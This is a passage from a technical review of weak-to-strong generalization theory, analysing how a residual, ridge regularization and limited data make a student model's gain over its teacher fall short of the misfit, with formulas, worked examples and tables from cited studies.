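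That seems right but incomplete, and "quality" needs to be relative to the task and the teacher. In the swapped experiments, the students' best heads were probably no better than their teachers, so the students could not have outperformed them. But as the example with the stray 0.3u₂ shows, a student can also do worse than its teacher when its best head is better.

### When regularization acts like a residual

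People often regularize the head, which can cause a loss even if the target is exactly linear in the features, as the earlier example of halved labels showed. With the features u₁ and u₂, a ridge penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector multiplies every fitted weight by 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.9 for λ = 1/9. If the target is u₁ and the labels are perfect, the student learns 0.9u₁ and has an error of 0.01, the same as if there were a residual of one per cent.

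Li and Cai treat this case by writing the training method as an operator T, which turns any set of labels into the function that the student learns. The student's error on clean labels is

B = ‖f − Tf‖² = ε + ‖Pf − Tf‖².

Shrinkage adds the second term to the residual. For the target with the product, the 10% shrinkage would raise B from 0.01 to 0.02.

Replacing ε by B in the earlier formulas is not sufficient, however. The exact gain, from their Proposition 4.1, is

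G = ‖e‖² − ‖Te‖² − B + 2⟨Te, f − Tf⟩.

The first two terms give the reduction in the teacher's error, and the third is the loss from the student's own error on clean labels. The last, a cross term, is positive if the error passed on by the teacher offsets the student's shrinkage, and negative if the two reinforce each other. Li and Cai prove that this term is zero for all targets and teachers only if T is an orthogonal projection, as it is for an unrestricted head.

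Compare two teachers for the target u₁, one that outputs 1.1u₁ and one that outputs 0.9u₁:

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain without the cross term | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1u₁ | 0.99u₁ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0121 | −0.0081 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9u₁ | 0.81u₁ | 0.01 | 0.0361 | 0.0081 | −0.0081 | −0.0261 |

The two teachers are equally accurate, but the first exaggerates the target and the second understates it. The student's shrinkage almost exactly corrects the first teacher's error and makes the second's worse. Without the cross term, the calculated gain has the wrong sign for the first teacher, and the calculated loss for the second is less than a third of the actual loss.

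The second loss, 0.0261, is also larger than B, which is 0.01, so the limit on an unrestricted head's loss does not carry over to ridge regression. When the target and the teacher's labels are both multiples of one feature with mean square 1, Li and Cai's formula reduces to

G = (1 − a)g[(1 + a)g − 2f],

where f and g are the weights in the target and the teacher's labels and a is the factor by which training shrinks the weight. With f = 1 and a = 0.9, the student loses for every g between 0 and about 1.05. The worst case is g ≈ 0.53, where the loss is about 0.053, or five times B.

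For slight shrinkage, this worst loss is about half the square root of B. It is an actual loss of accuracy, whereas the square root in the earlier bounds was only an error in judging the gain from the misfit. A small amount of regularization can therefore do more damage than a residual that produces the same error on clean labels.

Ridge regression shrinks a concept more when the concept depends on features with a small mean square. If the features are uncorrelated, it keeps a fraction m/(m + λ) of the component along a feature with mean square m. With λ = 0.1, it keeps 90% along a feature with mean square 0.9 and 50% along one with mean square 0.1. For a target with variance 1 that depends entirely on the second feature, the error on clean labels would be 0.25, although some head reproduces the target perfectly. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because training from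 zero weights fits the directions with large mean square first.

Regularizing with a spectral cutoff avoids the cross term. The cutoff discards directions with small eigenvalues and leaves the others unshrunk, so training is again a projection, but onto a smaller span. The formula G = ‖Qe‖² − ε holds for that span, with a residual that includes any part of the target in the discarded directions.

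Li and Cai give a general condition on the training method that guarantees the student is no worse than its teacher. The method must return the target exactly when trained on clean labels, and it must never increase the mean square of a function. Ridge regression with a positive penalty fails the first requirement for every target except zero. A ridge student can still do at least as well as its teacher if it filters out enough of the teacher's error to make up for its own shrinkage.

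The unfavourable alignment arises easily because teachers are often regularized too. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a ridge student trained on a ridge teacher's labels when the target is exactly linear in the features. They prove that the student cannot beat its teacher if the teacher's penalty is at or above a threshold. When the target's weight vector has length 1, this threshold is the noise variance times the ratio of features to training labels. Li and Cai trace the result to the cross term, since teacher and student both shrink the same true weights towards zero and the second shrinkage compounds the first.

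The calculations for this model include two teachers that differ only in the penalty, with a threshold of 0.5. The student's penalty is also 0.5.

| Teacher's penalty | Teacher's error | Gain without the cross term | Actual gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.168 | 0.106 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.076 | −0.156 | 0.611 |

These are limiting values for large models, and simulations with 400 features agree with them closely. For the heavily regularized teacher, omitting the cross term would wrongly give a gain instead of a loss. That teacher produces the less accurate student even though it is more accurate than the other teacher.

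## Why did experiments find the gain close to the misfit anyway?

A residual can make the gain much smaller than the misfit, yet Charikar and colleagues found the two nearly equal in their plots for regression tasks. The agreement held even for students whose features could not express the target exactly. This is unsurprising in the synthetic experiments, because their design kept the residual small. Judging by the paper's tables, the agreement on real molecules was poorer than the description of the plots suggests.

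### The experiments

The synthetic experiments used the same set-up as the role-reversal experiment, but without swapping the teacher and student. The student therefore had either the eight-layer network or the less noisy copy of the true network. In a third version, the student had the true network itself, so every target was realizable.

For each task, Charikar and colleagues estimated both errors and the misfit on 2,000 fresh inputs. In all three versions, they found that the gain was "more or less exactly the misfit". The result also held when they passed the head's output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function, even though the set of possible students is then no longer convex and so the theorem does not apply.

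In the experiments on real data, the student was MolBERT, a language model that reads molecules written as text. Fabian, Edlich and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular representation learning with language models and domain-relevant auxiliary tasks*, had pretrained it on about 1.6 million compounds. A linear head on its 768 features predicted solubility in water (the ESOL dataset), the free energy of dissolving in water (FreeSolv) or lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat (Lipop). The teachers were two-layer models with 8 to 96 features, pretrained for only two passes through the data, compared with MolBERT's hundred.

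Two more tests used text. A BERT model with 110 million parameters learned from smaller BERT models to grade essays by English learners on six criteria, such as grammar and cohesion. A French model with 335 million parameters learned from eight other French models to predict the ratings in reviews of public services. Charikar and colleagues report that the gain matched the misfit accurately on the molecules and that the text tasks largely followed the same trend.

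### What the tables show

For each teacher in the molecule experiments, the paper also lists the student's error and the teacher's error minus the misfit, both averaged over three data splits. The first minus the second is M − G, the amount by which the gain falls short of the misfit. The exact formula for the gain shows that this shortfall is 2⟨r, Qg⟩ for a fully fitted linear head.

The first three columns of numbers in the table below are for the teacher with the smallest difference between error and misfit. The last two columns cover all eight teachers.

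| Dataset | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's error | Shortfall | Median shortfall | Range of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.8969 | 1.0713 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| ESOL | −0.8880 | 1.3914 | 2.28 | 1.89 | 1.14 to 3.43 |
| FreeSolv | −0.1588 | 4.9967 | 5.16 | 3.10 | 0.09 to 6.53 |

The shortfall is positive for all 24 combinations of teacher and dataset, whereas the realizable theorem allows no shortfall. Measurement noise in the test labels does not explain this, because on average it adds the same amount to the teacher's and student's errors and so cancels out of the gain.

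On Lipop, the shortfalls are small compared with the students' errors. On ESOL, they are larger than the students' errors for four of the eight teachers. For the gain to come within 10% of the misfit in the ESOL row above, the misfit would have to be at least 22.8 and the teacher's error at least 21.9. An error that large seems implausible for the largest of the eight teachers, because it is more than six times the error of the worst student on this dataset.

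A plot can still show the gain rising steadily with the misfit, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's, and the misfit is the gain plus the shortfall. If the teachers' errors vary much more than the students' errors and the shortfalls, gain and misfit rise together, even if every gain is well below its misfit.

The individual numbers are noisy. On FreeSolv, the teacher with 24 features has a shortfall of only 0.09, but its error minus the misfit has a standard deviation of 4.9 across the three splits. The rows in the table are also extreme cases, and chance variation that lowers the teacher's error minus the misfit also raises the shortfall. The medians are a fairer summary, and they still show a large shortfall on ESOL and FreeSolv.

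### Residual or too little data?

If the head were fully fitted, the shortfall would put a lower limit on the residual. Write D for the shortfall. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D = 2⟨r, Qg⟩ is at most 2√(εM), and therefore

ε ≥ D²/(4M).

The tables do not list the misfit separately, so the lower limit on ε depends on the value assumed for it. For the Lipop row, where D is 0.174, ε would be at least 0.038 if the misfit were 0.2, and at least 0.015 if it were 0.5. For the ESOL row, ε would be at least 0.26 if the misfit were 5. If the teacher's labels contained the residual at exactly its true size, the shortfall would be 2ε. In that case ε would be about 0.09 on Lipop, 1.1 on ESOL and 2.6 on FreeSolv.

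The last two figures look too high. Fabian and colleagues trained a non-linear support vector machine on the same frozen features with correct labels. Its root-mean-square errors correspond to mean squared errors of about 0.36 on Lipop, 0.30 on ESOL and 2.3 on FreeSolv. If ε were 1.1 on ESOL, even the best linear head would have nearly four times the error of the support vector machine. That is possible, since the support vector machine is not restricted to the span, but a shortage of training data could produce the same shortfall without such a large residual.

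To see how, let d be the difference between the function that the student learned from its sample and the one it would have learned from unlimited inputs. Both are in the span, so d is too. Expanding the squares gives

D = 2⟨r, Qg⟩ + 2‖d‖² + 2⟨Pe, d⟩.

The last term averages to zero if the sampling error is as likely to point one way as the other. The middle term is always positive. In an example from the first section, a student trained on only two of the four possible inputs learned x₁ + 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. There d is x₂, the target is realizable, and the shortfall of 2 comes entirely from the term 2‖d‖².

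The molecular datasets are small enough for this term to matter. *Multi-View Molecular Representation Learning with Hierarchical Graphs and Contextualized Fingerprints* (2026) gives their full sizes as 4,200 molecules for Lipop, 1,128 for ESOL and 642 for FreeSolv, and the student's head has a weight for each of 768 features. By a standard formula for unregularized least squares with Gaussian features, the average of ‖d‖² is about M × k/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of weights, n is the number of training inputs and M is the misfit with unlimited data. Li and Cai use a formula of the same form for a related problem.

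| Experiment | Inputs | Weights | Shortfall from sampling alone, relative to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Lipop | at most 4,200 | 768 | at least 45% |
| ESOL | at most 1,128 | 768 | at least 430% |
| FreeSolv | at most 642 | 768 | formula does not apply |

On FreeSolv there are fewer molecules than weights, so a head can usually fit every training label exactly. The percentages for the molecules are only rough, because the training sets are smaller than the full datasets, which would increase the sampling error, while gradient descent may stop before it has fitted all the noise, which would reduce it. Sampling error could account for most of the shortfall on ESOL and FreeSolv, and perhaps on Lipop too, so the lower limit on ε is not safe to apply here. The tables do not include the error of a linear head trained on the correct labels, which would have given an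 upper limit on ε.

### When gain and misfit agree

With enough data, the shortfall as a fraction of the misfit is 2⟨r, Qg⟩/M, which can be small for two reasons. First, the residual may be small compared with the misfit. The fraction is at most 2√(ε/M), so the gain is within 10% of the misfit for any teacher if ε is below M/400. Second, the teacher's labels may be uncorrelated with the residual, like those of the uninformed teacher in the previous section. The gain then equals the misfit, however large the residual is.

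The design of the synthetic experiments made a small residual likely. When the student has the true network, ε is zero and a fully fitted linear head has a gain exactly equal to its misfit, so that version tests the training procedure more than the theory. When the student learned its own network, the pretraining tasks came from the same family as the later ones. Charikar and colleagues also kept the ten true heads fixed during pretraining and adjusted only the features, which pushed the student towards features that work with the true heads. Ten heads cannot determine all sixteen features, so some residual could remain.

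For the noisy copies, a rough calculation shows how close the agreement should be:

1. For small noise, the change in a network's output is proportional to the noise. The teacher's noise is five times the student's, so the teacher's error should be about 25 times the student's residual, or 25ε.
2. The two sets of noise are independent, so the teacher's error should be nearly uncorrelated with the residual. It should also lie almost entirely outside the student's span, because the teacher's head has already been fitted to features very similar to the student's.
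3. The gain is then about 25ε − ε = 24ε and the misfit about 25ε + ε = 26ε.

The gain should therefore be about 8% below the misfit, a difference that is easy to miss in a scatter plot. This teacher's labels contain the residual at nearly full size, but the residual is small compared with the teacher's other errors. Swapping teacher and student changes the gain to −24 units and leaves the misfit at 26, which fits the mirror-image plots of the role-reversal experiment.

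The results for non-convex heads have a similar explanation. For any student s, teacher g and target f, M − G = 2⟨s − f, s − g⟩. Once training has found the best fit, no small change to the weights brings the student closer to its teacher, so s − g is uncorrelated with every small change in the student's function that the weights allow. If the target is close to a function near s that the student can compute, then s − f is approximately such a change, and M − G is close to zero. Convexity therefore matters less when the student ends up near the target, because a small region of a curved set of functions is almost flat.

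The molecule experiments also favoured agreement between gain and misfit because they used much weaker teachers. Such teachers tend to have large errors for the student to remove and may have learned little of the residual. On Lipop, the shortfall drops from 0.17 for the teacher with 96 features to 0.04 for the one with 8, as expected if smaller teachers learned less of the residual. On ESOL, however, the two smallest teachers have the largest shortfalls. Sampling error could explain this, since the head has more to overfit when the labels fit the student's features poorly.

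Neither condition becomes more likely to hold as teachers improve. A better teacher usually leaves a smaller misfit and captures more of the residual, so finding the gain close to the misfit with very weak teachers is limited evidence that the two will be close with stronger ones.

### Choosing among teachers by error minus misfit

Charikar and colleagues also suggest a practical use for their theorem. Suppose someone has trained one student on each of several teachers and wants to deploy the best student. Apart from the error terms, a student's error is at most its teacher's error minus the misfit, so they propose choosing the student for which this difference is smallest.

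The rule picked the best of eight students on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, it picked the fourth best, whose error of 5.00 was 30% higher than the lowest, 3.84. Their verdict is that the heuristic works "quite well", but a simpler rule did at least as well in these tests. Choosing the student of the largest teacher, the one with 96 features, also finds the best student on Lipop and ESOL, and on FreeSolv it gives an error of 4.78. Rank correlations calculated from the same tables compare the two rules across all eight students:

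| Dataset | Rank correlation of student's error with teacher's error minus misfit | Rank correlation of student's error with smallness of teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | 0.57 | 0.93 |

These correlations are imprecise because each dataset has only eight teachers. But they give no reason to prefer the heuristic to teacher size, except on Lipop, where the shortfalls are smallest.

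The heuristic ranks students correctly if the shortfall is the same for all of them. A residual can make the shortfall differ between students. For a fully fitted linear head, the teacher's error minus the misfit equals the student's error minus 2tε, where t is again the multiple of the residual in the teacher's labels. The heuristic therefore favours teachers whose labels include the full residual or exaggerate it, although the student discards that part of the labels.

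For example, let the residual be 0.1x₁x₂, so ε is 0.01. One teacher's labels contain 0.3x₁x₂, and its error inside the span is 0.08. Its total error is 0.12 and the misfit is 0.09, so the total error minus the misfit is 0.03. Another teacher's labels contain 0.1x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁x₃, and its error inside the span is 0.06. Its total error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.05, so the difference is 0.05. The heuristic selects the first teacher's student, even though its error is 0.09 and the second student's is 0.07.

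The rule also requires the teacher's error, which takes correct labels to measure. Anyone who has those labels can usually measure each student's error directly, which avoids the problem of unequal shortfalls. The rule is therefore useful mainly when someone knows the teachers' errors but no longer has the labels.

Choosing the student with the largest gain would be worse. Li and Cai prove that, when several teachers are available, maximizing the gain can lead to a student arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, a teacher with an error of 10 and a student with an error of 2 have a gain of 8, while a teacher with an error of 1.5 and a student with an error of 1 have a gain of only 0.5, even though the second student is better. The same objection applies to choosing teachers with a large misfit, an idea that Charikar and colleagues raise as an open question.

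### Later tests

Follow-up work has mostly tested other relationships. The closest work to a test of this one is by Mulgund and Pabbaraju, who ran classification experiments on text and images and found that the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. The two agreed better when they measured errors against the best student instead of the true labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reused the three molecular datasets with 150 teachers, but they used them to predict the student's error from the two models' features.

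In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) criticize the earlier misfit bounds for leaving the error term largely implicit, and derive an explicit one. In their experiments, they train all the parameters of GPT-2 and Qwen language models, not just a head, and split the student's loss into bias and variance instead of comparing gain with misfit.

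Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when the errors were structured. The experiments don't show how often real teachers resemble the structured case.

For regression, the evidence that the gain stays close to the misfit therefore comes mainly from the original experiments. A more informative test would use many more labelled examples than features, and teachers accurate enough for their labels to capture part of the residual.

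## How do other weak-to-strong theories handle the residual?

The misfit theorem is one of several explanations of how a student can outperform its teacher. Other theories attribute the gain to noise that the student averages out, to training that stops before the student has copied every mistake, or to the tendency of similar inputs to share a label. For an unrestricted linear head with unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, the student's squared error is always ‖Pe‖² + ε, where ‖Pe‖² is the teacher's error inside the student's span and ε is the residual. Most of the other theories explain why the first term can be small and deal with the residual mainly through their assumptions.

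### Noise in the teacher's training labels

Dong and colleagues consider a teacher that fitted some of the noise in its training labels. The student mostly averages out the part of the resulting error that lies in directions the student's features lack.

Let the teacher's features span d_T dimensions and the student's d_S. The overlap d_TS is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, so it is zero if they are perpendicular. The teacher fits n clean labels with noise variance σ², and the student fits N inputs labelled by the teacher. Theorem 1 splits the student's error into variance, which comes from the noise, and bias, which remains after averaging over the noise. For Gaussian features and no ridge penalty,

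student's variance = σ²/(n − d_T − 1) × [d_TS + (d_S/N)(d_T − d_TS)],

student's bias ≤ teacher's bias + ε.

The paper writes ρ_s for ε. The teacher's own variance is σ²d_T/(n − d_T − 1), so the student keeps the variance in the overlapping dimensions and multiplies the rest by d_S/N. Subtracting the student's error from the teacher's gives a lower bound on the average gain:

G ≥ σ²(d_T − d_TS)(1 − d_S/N)/(n − d_T − 1) − ε.

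The penalty is ε, which is also the largest possible loss for an unrestricted head. The first term shrinks as the teacher gets more clean labels, while ε stays the same, so for any positive ε the guarantee eventually becomes vacuous. Dong and colleagues assume that the approximation errors of the two models, ε and ρ_w, add up to far less than σ². That is enough when n is a small multiple of d_T. Larger n requires a stricter condition, that ε be small compared with roughly σ²d_T/n.

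Their bound on the performance gap recovered has the same dependence on n. With q = n − d_T − 1, the share recovered is at least

1 − d_TS/d_T − (d_S/N)(d_T − d_TS)/d_T − (q/d_T)(ε/σ²) − ((q + d_T)/d_T)(ρ_w/σ²).

The last two terms grow with q, so the bound is highest when the teacher has as few clean labels as the theorem allows.

In their simulations, the target uses 300 directions, the student's features cover the first 100, and the teacher's cover 200 that partly overlap with the student's. With a noise variance of 0.01, the student beats its teacher at both low and high overlap. With a noise variance of 0.0004, about equal to the summed approximation errors, the student can fail to beat its teacher.

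The design also shows that the assumption can hold even when the concept is not close to linear in the student's features. When the overlap is 10, the teacher has directions 91 to 290. The stated distribution of targets then gives an average target variance of about 0.00031, with ε about 0.000055 and ρ_w about 0.00026. Both approximation errors are tiny next to the noise variance of 0.01. Yet the residual is about 17% of the target's variance, and the teacher's features miss about 81% of that variance.

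The teacher in this design also has nearly every direction that makes up the student's residual, so its labels contain the residual at almost full size. This is the least favourable case for the student. With unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, the lower bound on the gain stays positive up to about 35,000 clean labels when the noise variance is 0.01, but only up to about 1,600 when it is 0.0004. With 1,201 clean labels, the lower bound on the share recovered is 0.77 when the noise variance is 0.01 and negative when it is 0.0004.

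### Distance from the student trained on true labels

Xue and colleagues compare the student with a copy of itself trained on true labels. They call the mean squared difference between the two PredGap. Let y be the vector of true labels on the student's training inputs, and let P_T and P_S be scaled projections onto the main directions of the teacher's and student's features. Up to terms that vanish as the dataset grows, Theorem 3.8 states that PredGap is the mean square of

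P_S(I − P_T)y.

Here (I − P_T)y is the part of the labels that the teacher cannot learn, and P_S keeps the portion of it that the student can represent. For an unregularized head with unlimited data, PredGap is ‖Pe‖².

The residual is in the other student's error, and two formulas combine this ceiling error with PredGap. With little regularization and well-conditioned features,

student's error ≈ PredGap + ceiling error.

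In general, only the triangle inequality holds:

√(student's error) ≤ √PredGap + √(ceiling error).

In the earlier example with an error of 0.06 inside the span and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives the correct 0.07 and the second allows up to 0.12. Xue and colleagues note that PredGap alone is a good estimate if the ceiling error is close to zero, which they consider plausible for a superhuman student. Their result on benign overfitting, where the student fits the teacher's mistakes in training but generalizes well, also assumes a ceiling error close to zero. In their example, the teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, but one of the student's features equals the true label.

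A residual can also change PredGap. Suppose the student's only feature is x₁, the target is x₁ + δx₁x₂, and the teacher's only feature is x₁ + x₁x₂, so the teacher cannot separate the two terms. Its best fit gives both terms the weight (1 + δ)/2, and the student copies that weight for x₁. PredGap is then (1 − δ)²/4, which is 0.25 without a residual, 0.2025 for δ = 0.1 and 0.3025 for δ = −0.1, although ε is just 0.01 in the last two cases. One of the paper's upper bounds on PredGap includes the square root of the ceiling error to allow for this.

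For practical use, Xue and colleagues replace the unknown labels with a worst case. Their metric is the largest factor by which P_S(I − P_T) can stretch any vector of labels, and computing it takes only the two models' features on unlabelled inputs. They tested it in three settings:

- 150 small transformers taught MolBERT to predict molecular properties;
- 22 text-embedding models taught a stronger one to make moral judgements;
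- 28 language models taught Qwen-7B to answer questions and classify reviews, with all of its parameters trained.

The last two settings involved 52 language models, including the two students. The metric correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. It also reflected differences that model size does not. For example, some small teachers produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the small teachers were pretrained longer.

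However, each comparison kept the student and the task fixed and varied only the teacher. If the additive formula holds, the residual adds the same amount to the student's error under every teacher and doesn't change the ranking, so the rank correlation could be strong whatever the size of the residual. The metric also can't distinguish the target 2x₁ + x₂ from 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂, because it does not use the target. It can help choose a teacher for a given student, but it can't show whether the student will outperform that teacher.

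### Random features and early stopping

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. That layer's outputs are the features, and training adjusts only a linear head. The teacher has few units and fits the true target as well as those units allow. The student has many more units, starts from zero and trains on the teacher's labels by gradient descent until some stopping time.

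Early stopping is essential here because a very wide student trained to convergence reproduces its teacher. After time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the teacher's component along a direction with eigenvalue λ, so it learns directions with large eigenvalues first. If the target lies entirely in those directions, the teacher's output in all other directions is error, and stopping early leaves most of it out.

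Assumption 6.1 of the paper makes this condition exact by requiring the target to lie in the leading K directions of the student's kernel, all with nonzero eigenvalues, which rules out a residual. Under this assumption, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's tends to zero for ReLU networks as the teacher gets wider. With a further approximation, the student's error is at most of order the teacher's error to the power 1.49, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a linear network with a suitable input distribution, the power is 2.

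ReLU networks of this type cannot represent polynomial components of odd degree three or higher, so the theorem covers only even polynomials plus a linear term. Suppose the target also had a cubic component of size ε. The teacher has the same kind of units, so its labels would contain none of that component, and the teacher's and student's errors would both rise by ε. The difference between the errors would stay the same, but their ratio would shrink. If the errors were 0.01 and 0.0001 without the cubic term, an ε of 0.01 would raise them to 0.02 and 0.0101, reducing the improvement from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 2.

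*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) allows targets with components of several degrees, which the student learns at different speeds. Its formulas apply to an infinitely wide student in the limit of many input dimensions. For ReLU networks, they rely on a Gaussian approximation that agrees closely with the paper's simulations.

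If the student stops training after learning the target's components up to some degree, its error is at least the target's energy above that degree. This lower bound acts like ε, except that longer training reduces it. Oliveira and Paquette consider stopping times before the student starts to copy most of the teacher's error. They prove that the student then improves on its teacher by a growing factor exactly when the unlearned energy is negligible compared with the teacher's error. A better teacher makes this condition harder to satisfy, as with the 4ε threshold for the misfit.

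Two of their examples have a large degree-two component and a small degree-four component, with inputs of dimension d.

1. The teacher has d³ units, enough for degree two but not for degree four, and the degree-four energy is of order 1/d. The teacher's error is also of order 1/d, and no stopping time gives the student an error of smaller order.
2. The teacher has d⁵ units and can learn both components, and the degree-four energy is of order d⁻⁵. The teacher's error is of order d⁻³, and the best student's is of order d⁻⁵, the teacher's error to the power 5/3. The power is below 2 because, by the time the student has learned the degree-four component, it has also copied some of the teacher's error.

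In the first example, the student's features can express the missing component, but the teacher's labels barely contain it. The floor is therefore part of ‖Pe‖², and it would remain even if ε were zero or the student had richer features.

### Limited data and limited width

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression models that see each training example once. If a model learns directly from true labels, the part of the target outside its span acts as extra label noise, raising the effective noise variance from σ² to σ² + ε. This residual remains as error and also makes the fitted weights less accurate.

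When a student learns from a teacher, the variance of the corresponding noise is the misfit, so the earlier estimate of sampling error was proportional to the misfit.

However, the paper's weak-to-strong theorem assumes that both models can represent everything in the underlying basis, so ε is zero, and that the target uses only a few directions. Given enough teacher-labelled inputs, the student then beats its teacher by filtering out noise from the teacher's training. A more general theorem in the paper allows a residual, but it bounds how far the student's error exceeds the lowest error its features permit. The residual cancels out of that difference, so the bound alone does not determine whether the student beats its teacher.

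Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask whether the student needs any advantage. In their first model, teacher and student use the same p features, the target is exactly linear in them, and neither model uses regularization or early stopping. With p or more teacher-labelled inputs, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. With m < p inputs, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in a random m-dimensional subspace, so it loses some of the target along with some of the teacher's error. Limited data therefore has an effect similar to a residual, even though ε is zero.

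Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how quickly the variances of the features fall. If the i-th largest variance is i^(−α) with α between 1 and 2, the student outperforms a teacher trained on noisy labels whenever m is a fixed fraction of p, in the limit of large p. For α between 2 and about 2.41, that fraction must exceed a threshold for the student to outperform the teacher.

Their second model gives the student N_S random combinations of the p inputs as features. If N_S is below p, a target that is linear in the inputs generally lies outside the student's span, which leaves a true residual. If both N_S and m exceed p, the residual is zero, but the student copies the teacher, so the gain is also zero.

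A narrow student often does worse than its teacher. Suppose all inputs have equal variance, the target has variance 1, and the teacher and student can represent randomly chosen fractions a and b of the input directions. With unlimited teacher labels, the average residual is 1 − b, and the part of the teacher's error that the student drops is on average (1 − a)(1 − b). The average gain is the difference, −a(1 − b), which is negative for every b below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the student drops 0.05 of error but has a residual of 0.1.

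Zeinalpour and Najafi avoid this outcome by placing the target in high-variance directions, which a student of limited width captures more fully than other directions. When width is the scarcer resource, the student improves on its teacher only if N_S exceeds an explicit threshold.

### Robustness on neighbouring inputs

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces linearity with an assumption about which inputs are similar. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same label.

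Suppose the teacher mislabels a fraction α of the inputs in one true class. If the student is correct and robust on a large set of inputs that the teacher labelled correctly, it must also be correct on all their neighbours, including those that the teacher mislabelled. The theory assumes that if this set makes up a share u of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours make up more than a share cu of the mislabelled ones. The number c measures this *expansion*.

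Let D be the fraction of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and v the fraction on which it is not robust. Under some further conditions, Theorem 4.1 gives

student's error ≤ 2αv/(1 − 2α) + D + α(1 − 3c/2).

The closest counterpart of ε is v, because it adds directly to the bound and is zero for an ideal student. Its coefficient grows with the teacher's error, from about 0.28 at α = 0.11 to about 1.9 at α = 0.33. But a student whose features cannot express the concept may also have to reject some of the teacher's correct labels, which raises the disagreement D. Both theories allow for a student that cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. However, all disagreement with the teacher raises the bound in this theory, whereas the misfit theorem counts all of it as gain.

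The bound guarantees an improvement only if 2αv/(1 − 2α) + D is below 3cα/2. The paper tests the theory on film reviews. The teacher only checks for the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student is a linear classifier on pretrained text features.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Measured c | Disagreement | Limit, 3cα/2 | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.140 | 0.04 |
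| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.246 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the guarantee allows a non-robust share of up to about 7%. For positive reviews, the disagreement alone exceeds the limit, and the student did slightly worse than its teacher. These results cover one task, and the values of c come from a heuristic search that may have missed sets with less expansion.

Complete robustness is a strong requirement, and the paper also proves a version for students that give most neighbours the same label. That version needs a stronger form of expansion, in which a few unusual neighbours cannot account for most of the coverage. Its bound still includes a non-robust share.

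### When training changes the features

Practitioners usually train all of a model's parameters, which might let the student learn what its original features lacked. A common approximation treats fine-tuning a large model as fitting a linear head to a much longer list of features, the derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter. Dong and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both use this approximation to extend their theories to full fine-tuning. The longer list includes the original features, so the residual can shrink, but the student may also copy more of its teacher's error, as with any richer set of features.

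If training changes the features, the formula G = ‖Qe‖² − ε still holds for the final features, as long as the head on top of them fits the teacher as closely as possible. But training selects those features for how well they fit the teacher's labels. Suppose the target is 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂ and the teacher adds a stray x₁x₃, so its error is 1. A student with the fixed features x₁ and x₂ drops both products and has an error of ¼.

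Now suppose training can add one feature. The best feature for fitting the teacher is ½x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, which lets the student match its teacher exactly. The new feature is correlated with the missing product, so the residual falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the student's error rises from 0.25 to 1.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, identify conditions under which a student learns useful features from a teacher that lacks them. Each input belongs to one of two classes and contains noise plus easy signals, hard signals or both. A hard signal can appear with either a plus or a minus sign. The teacher is a linear network, in which the two signs have opposite effects, so it is right only half the time on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer ReLU network with a trainable first layer. It can use one filter for each sign and add their outputs, so it detects the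 signal either way. Oh and colleagues prove that two filters per class are enough for some student to make no errors.

The counterpart of ε is therefore zero for the architecture, but training still has to find such a student. The proof requires enough inputs with both easy and hard signals. The teacher can label these correctly from the easy signal, which gives the student correct labels for learning the hard one. A student that never learns the hard signals would presumably be at chance on inputs that contain only those signals. If 10% of inputs were like this, its error would be about 5% even if it made no mistakes elsewhere.

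The outcome also depends on the amount of data and on when training stops. With scarce data, the number of examples determines whether the student comes close to the best possible accuracy or overfits harmfully. With abundant data, the student can reach almost zero test error while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. In experiments, training it until it agreed with all of them raised its test error back to about the teacher's level. Feature learning can therefore remove the residual in this setting, but something other than the student's features then has to keep it from copying the teacher.

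The table compares the treatment of the residual, or its nearest counterpart, in each theory.

| Theory | Assumption about the target | How the residual enters | What happens as it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Approximation errors are far below the label noise | Added to the bound on the student's bias | It outweighs the noise removed, sooner if the teacher has more clean labels |
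| Xue and colleagues | No exact linearity for the main theorem | Through the error of a student trained on true labels | The student's error rises, but the label-free metric does not change |
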